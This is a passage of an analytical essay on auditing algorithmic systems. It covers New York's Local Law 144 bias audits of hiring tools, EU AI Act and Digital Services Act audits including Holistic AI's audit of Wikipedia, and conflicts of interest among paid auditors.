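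Holistic AI had already raised the problem with the city in a comment of 20 January 2023, listed in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The company warned about small samples and about bimodal distributions, where scores cluster around two values, as they do in both groups above. The final rules kept the median but added the 2% exclusion. Others had also complained about sample sizes, so it's unclear how much the company's comment contributed.

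### How much access the law needs

Koshiyama and colleagues write in the 2024 article that Local Law 144 requires Level 4 access, so that the auditor can measure differences in outcomes between groups. By their own definitions, Level 3 is enough, because the city's formulas don't use the true outcomes that Level 4 adds. The article gives the impact ratio as an example of what an auditor can calculate at Level 3.

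The word "outcome" may have caused the confusion, since it can mean either the tool's decision or what later happened to the candidate. An employer's record of who advanced could also serve as the true outcome if the developers had trained the tool to predict who would advance. But the auditor would still only count who advanced in each group, without comparing the tool's predictions with anything.

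Calculating an impact ratio requires even less access than Level 3. Filippi and her co-authors say they usually have only the model's outputs, not the model itself or the candidates' records. Those outputs and the group labels are enough to calculate the ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide the manner of access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may therefore ask for more than the law requires, but the rules don't require the employer to pay for a deeper audit.

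### What happened in practice

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about lower-paid work.

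These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some might not use such a tool, and others might have decided that theirs is outside the definition. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know how much weight a company gives a score, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

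The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Selective publication probably explains part of this, since several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed two groups below 0.8. Publishing a low ratio can help someone suing the employer, whereas the city's maximum fine, on the researchers' reading, is $547,500 a year. Employers had also left out 20% of ratios under the 2% exclusion. Holistic AI's audit of the property company Lendlease did not report the impact ratios for race or ethnicity that the rules require, possibly because data on candidates' race was missing.

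*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, describes the difficulties from the auditors' side. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the data and may refuse to release them. One auditor said that the guidance on selecting data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because about half the national population is female. The department's change from the average to the median partway through caused further delay. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements and reliability among the problems they met while building software for these audits at the auditing firm Eticas.

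More reports appeared later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. That is still few for a city with many thousands of employers, though nobody knows how many should have published one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city department responsible for the law had enforced it. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

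According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. This is a serious weakness in a complaint-based system, because candidates who don't know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain. The department has agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Lawyers at DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement in 2026, but better enforcement alone would not extend the law to tools outside the city's definition.

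### Whether the tool measures anything

A tool that rejected applicants at random would usually have impact ratios close to 1.0, at least in large groups. Liz O'Sullivan of the audit company Parity wrote to the city in 2022 that a tool can look fair simply because it doesn't work. She said that vendors had approached Parity with tools based on pseudoscience, and that Parity refused to audit them.

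Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and Rumman Chowdhury developed the objection in a 2022 article on hiring algorithms and pseudoscience, arguing that auditing practices fail to address the assumptions about human nature and ability behind many of these tools. For example, a video tool meant to infer conscientiousness from people's faces could give men and women equal scores without actually measuring conscientiousness.

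Some tools appear to fail even simple checks. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. In a stability audit, also from 2022, Alene Rhea and colleagues tested two commercial systems that predict personality from résumés and online profiles. One often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

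The framework's robustness vertical covers failures of this kind, including whether a system works properly with a range of inputs and gives the same result under the same conditions. Local Law 144 does not require tests for these failures, but an auditor with Level 2 access could run them by submitting one résumé in two formats, or an interview in the wrong language, without knowing how the candidates later performed.

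Consistency isn't enough, however, because a tool that scored people by the length of their surnames would be perfectly consistent. Robustness also includes accuracy, and an auditor could expose such a tool by comparing its scores with good evidence of performance at work. But companies often have only managers' ratings or past hiring decisions, which may be biased.

Employers lack performance data for the people they rejected. If a company hires only candidates who score above 70, an auditor can't tell from its records whether those who scored 50 would have done just as well. The company could find out by hiring some applicants without regard to their scores and comparing their work a year later.

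## Turning an audit into assurance, by law and as a business

An employer that has tested whether its hiring tool works still has to convince applicants, customers and regulators who never saw the tests. For Koshiyama and colleagues, this is the purpose of assurance, which follows testing and mitigation.

### From test results to a certificate

The auditor first combines the technical results with a governance review and an impact assessment. They then match the findings to the standards and laws that apply, and compile documentation to support certification and insurance.

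In the earlier example, a lender's developers retrained a credit model that treated men and women differently. An impact assessment would cover who could be harmed if the model is wrong, who would be liable and whether staff can overrule it. No one can answer these questions by testing the model. The auditor would then look for general guidance, such as the UK data protection regulator's advice on explaining AI decisions, and for financial regulators' rules. The audit trail would record the data, tests and changes so that someone else could check the conclusion later.

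Matching the findings to standards is the hardest step, because some of the documents the article cites are not ones a system can pass or fail. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, mainly defines terms. Organisations can be certified under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023 and which the article does not discuss. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so certification would not show whether the lender's model is fair.

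Koshiyama and his co-authors favour traffic lights for monitoring. Green means that a system complies and performs well, amber that it complies but performs poorly, and red that it does not comply. The lender might set green for a parity difference between men and women of up to 0.05, amber for up to 0.1 and red for anything higher. An executive could read the light without knowing what a parity difference is, but would be unlikely to ask who chose 0.1 or why 0.099 and 0.101 should get different colours.

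A certificate could cover a system, or a person such as a "responsible AI officer", modelled on the data protection officer. Engineers might need a licence or membership of a professional body. The article also suggests separate certificates for robustness, explainability, privacy and fairness. These would be more informative than a single certificate, but a lender could advertise its privacy certificate and not mention fairness. Koshiyama and colleagues leave open who should issue certificates and whether the issuer should be separate from the auditor.

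They expect insurance to follow, with prices that reflect the risks in each vertical. Insurance could also discipline auditors, though the article does not mention this. An insurer that relies on a lenient audit may have to pay for the mistake, whereas the auditor's client benefits from leniency until something goes wrong. However, insurers set prices from past losses, and a new kind of system has no record of losses.

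A declaration of conformity covers only the rules the auditor checked the system against, so a hiring tool could get excellent results in New York's bias audit and still break the law by discriminating against disabled applicants.

### Regulation in Brussels and London

Koshiyama and colleagues predict that audits will become compulsory. They also want the law to set a minimum level of access for auditors, because executives and regulators without technical training are poorly equipped to choose one.

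They are less happy with proposals to label whole sectors high-risk. They argue that companies would avoid those sectors, and that even "a simple healthcare booking chatbot" could become too expensive to run. Medicine is also where some of the riskiest systems could save the most lives. They also have doubts about classifying systems by use, because it is unclear how a regulator would assess unintended consequences.

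The chatbot objection, aimed partly at the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, was overstated even then. The Commission proposed to treat a system as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. It gave a hospital's appointment scheduling system as an example of a use that would normally fall outside the category.

The EU's AI Act, which member states finally approved six days after the article came out, also classifies individual systems as high-risk rather than whole sectors. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that already needs an outside check under EU law. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A chatbot that only books appointments is not on the list, though it generally has to tell people they are dealing with a machine.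 Listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people. A tool that scores job applicants on their personal characteristics would therefore usually remain high-risk.

The forecast of compulsory audits is less accurate for hiring, the field Koshiyama and his colleagues have studied most closely. Under the Act, the provider of a hiring system carries out its own conformity assessment. Outside assessors mainly review regulated products and some biometric systems. New York requires an outsider to perform one narrow test, while the EU lets the company assess its own compliance with much broader requirements, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Act as adopted applied these requirements to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December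 2027 at the latest.

British policy relied more on a market for assurance. *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022), which Koshiyama co-wrote, reviews a plan that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, published in December 2021. The CDEI hoped for an assurance industry like those in accounting and cybersecurity. Private firms would check that organisations followed good practice, freeing regulators to concentrate on "high-risk, contentious, or novel areas".

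The plan's central idea is "justified trust". People may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does, and assurance should supply the evidence to correct both mistakes. The CDEI also recognised the danger of "ethics washing", where a company has its AI audited selectively to improve its reputation. Barrance and colleagues report that the CDEI wanted independent verification of assurance to avoid conflicts of interest. Their paper lists Holistic AI among its affiliations, so they had a commercial interest in the industry the plan would create.

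### What a Digital Services Act auditor may see

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an outside audit at least once a year. Koshiyama and colleagues write that DSA audits require only process access, the lowest of their seven levels of access, because auditors assess the procedures a platform uses to reduce risk.

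The rules for these audits are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), published three months before the article. They also require a platform to give its auditor all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and access to its IT systems, testing environments and premises. The auditor must test algorithmic systems if there are reasonable doubts that the platform complies. Holistic AI notes in its summary of the rules that platforms must explain their algorithmic systems to the auditor.

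The article's claim is more accurate as a description of the minimum. An auditor without such doubts must still test the platform's internal controls, but may not have to run the algorithm. Many auditors seem to have stayed near that minimum. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first 19 reports, published in late 2024. The auditors often checked samples of platforms' decisions and disclosures, but she found little evidence of independent testing beyond what the platforms provided.

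The Commission's rules also specify how certain an auditor must be, which the framework does not. They require "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty that the platform complies. Accountants distinguish this from "limited assurance", which means only that the auditor has found no evidence of a material error. An auditor who read 50 of the lender's loan files and noticed nothing wrong might offer limited assurance. To offer reasonable assurance, they would need enough evidence to state that the lender complies. Zornetta points out that auditors have rarely applied such a strict standard to anything as qualitative as a company's internal systems.

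### Holistic AI's audit of Wikipedia

Holistic AI carried out one of those 19 audits, for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. *Policies and risk-mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* (Fahy, Trogrlić and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit in detail.

The auditors examined only what the Foundation did, and excluded the volunteers who write and moderate the encyclopaedia. This makes legal sense, because the Commission treats the Foundation as Wikipedia's sole operator. But the auditors observed that volunteers do most of the moderation that keeps disinformation out. The audit could therefore assess how the Foundation supports the volunteers, but not how well the volunteers remove false claims.

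The Foundation had listed 11 systemic risks. The auditors considered whether it had identified them correctly and whether its countermeasures were reasonable, proportionate and effective. They thought the risk of election disinformation was higher than usual because 2024 was a busy election year, anyone can edit Wikipedia, and readers may find an encyclopaedia more credible than a social media post. They reviewed the Foundation's policies, its training for editors, its disinformation response team and its 24-hour channel for bomb threats against polling stations, and found these measures satisfactory. The auditors also spoke to volunteers, according to a statement from the Foundation in Holistic AI's *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*.

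These are mostly judgments about arrangements. Sampling false edits to election pages and measuring how long they lasted would give stronger evidence that the measures work.

On risk assessment and mitigation, the auditors gave a verdict of "positive with comments", meaning that the Foundation complied but could improve. They asked for more detail on how risks vary by region and language, and on how and when the Foundation would carry out each measure. *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that the auditors also found that the Foundation did not provide its terms of use in every official EU language. This affected eight countries, including Italy and Poland, but the auditors did not consider it material.

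The auditors recommended separate terms of use for the EU, but the Foundation instead offered to make its existing terms less US-centric. It did more about languages. Its second risk assessment considered smaller language communities, which have fewer editors to catch false content, and cited a report on disinformation in the Croatian Wikipedia.

Zornetta describes Wikipedia as the only platform that fully complied, meeting all 77 applicable requirements, but her table leaves out the auditors' comments. The accounting firm KPMG, which audited some of the other platforms, found comments in all 19 reports. Wikimedia's report was the only one without a negative conclusion.

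That result may mean that Holistic AI was lenient, or that Wikipedia had fewer ways to break the rules because it has no advertising or marketplace. A single audit is not enough to separate these explanations. Holistic AI and FTI Consulting, which audited X, were the only auditors that did not use ISAE 3000, the usual international standard for assurance on non-financial information. But FTI found X non-compliant on nine requirements, more than any other platform except Booking.com, so not using the standard did not always lead to a lenient report.

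### From audits towards software

Holistic AI still sells audits. Its *Independent Audit under the Digital Services Act* offers a legal and technical review, full and redacted reports, and recommendations suited to the platform. The company has also carried out bias audits under New York's hiring law.

Holistic AI now gives more prominence to its Governance Platform, software that companies use to track their AI systems, manage the risks and prepare for regulation. One customer, the American staffing company Allegis Group, says the software gives it a clearer view of where it uses AI. Holistic AI also names Unilever among the companies it has served, and one of the 2024 article's 22 authors worked there.

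Holistic AI (2024) announced the Wikipedia audit on a page that now advertises "continuous risk testing, and compliance proof — on autopilot". Automation is commercially appealing because a company can sell the same software to many customers and charge them every year, whereas an audit takes up experts' time.

There is also a technical case for the shift. A model can change the day after its annual audit, and continuous monitoring might catch any resulting problem. AI agents, such as the gym-booking agent in the company's August brief, need this monitoring more because their failures may appear only in use.

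But "autopilot" is a poor description of work that depends on contested choices, such as which measure of fairness to use. The customer also runs and pays for the software, so its output is closer to a company's own financial accounts than to an auditor's opinion on them.

### Who pays and who sets the criteria

Under the DSA, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. X replaced its auditor, FTI, after the first round. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI's report had been relatively critical, with negative opinions even on matters that the Commission was investigating. Other auditors often gave no verdict on such matters, including on 14 requirements each for Facebook and Instagram. X may have had other reasons for the change, but it could still make auditors who want to keep their clients less willing to criticize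 them.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't undermine the analogy. The lack of settled rules matters more, because a DSA auditor has to define the criteria using benchmarks that the platform supplies. Zornetta quotes Claire Pershan, who wrote for the Mozilla Foundation that companies could provide the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". When the Commission consulted major auditing firms, they also objected that leaving the criteria to auditors would make reports harder to compare and could weaken auditors' independence.

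Holistic AI has another potential conflict of interest, because its founders helped write an audit method and the company sells both software and audits. An auditor who helped devise a method may be slow to see its faults, and one who hopes to sell the client a software subscription has a reason not to upset that client.

The DSA restricts some of these combinations. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules would prohibit the combined service Kazim described to Behrens if the firm provided the remedies as separate consulting work. The DSA allows recommendations in the audit report itself, and requires them when the opinion isn't fully positive.

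Holistic AI's case study presents the Foundation as an audit client and Allegis as a software customer, but its marketing blurs the two roles. In the case study, Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Foundation, says the team's interpretation of the DSA allowed the Foundation to "complete our audit ahead of schedule". On the page that sells DSA audits, Holistic AI quotes him as saying that it "helped us meet DSA requirements ahead of schedule". The second quotation makes Holistic AI sound more like an adviser than an auditor.

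Accreditation is one possible remedy. Barrance and colleagues report that the CDEI suggested Britain's national accreditation body could work with the British Computer Society. Accreditation could keep out unqualified auditors, but it would affect auditors' incentive to please clients only if the accrediting body inspected audits and could withdraw its approval.

Fixed criteria would stop platforms from setting the standards they are audited against. They would also give companies a fixed target, and the CDEI warned that openness about a system can encourage changes that only appear to solve a problem. New York used fixed formulas, and some employers still withheld their results.

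Public reports let readers compare auditors as well as platforms. Outsiders cannot challenge a weak benchmark without seeing it, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the platforms' own benchmarks among the useful disclosures in the first round of audits.

Access for outside researchers would provide a check that the audited company doesn't pay for. In X's case, FTI concluded that the company was meeting its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission had reached the opposite view in its preliminary findings. Researchers who had asked X for data would have known how it handled their requests, which a review of its internal procedures could miss.

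Stricter rules on independence limit the choice of auditors, because few firms have both the required expertise and no other business with the platforms. EY alone carried out nine of the first 19 audits. Zornetta thinks smaller specialists such as Holistic AI may bring knowledge of platforms that large accounting firms lack, but she is not convinced that any of the first audits was thorough enough.

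Commercial auditors can also examine systems that researchers usually can't access, and they can add to the capacity of regulators, who may struggle to enforce even a narrow law like New York's. The best evidence in their favour comes from the first round of DSA audits. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* reports that every platform except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion from an auditor it was paying, so payment clearly didn't guarantee approval. Even so, paid auditors may report the faults they find without looking hard enough for others, which would fit their heavy reliance on the platforms' own documents.
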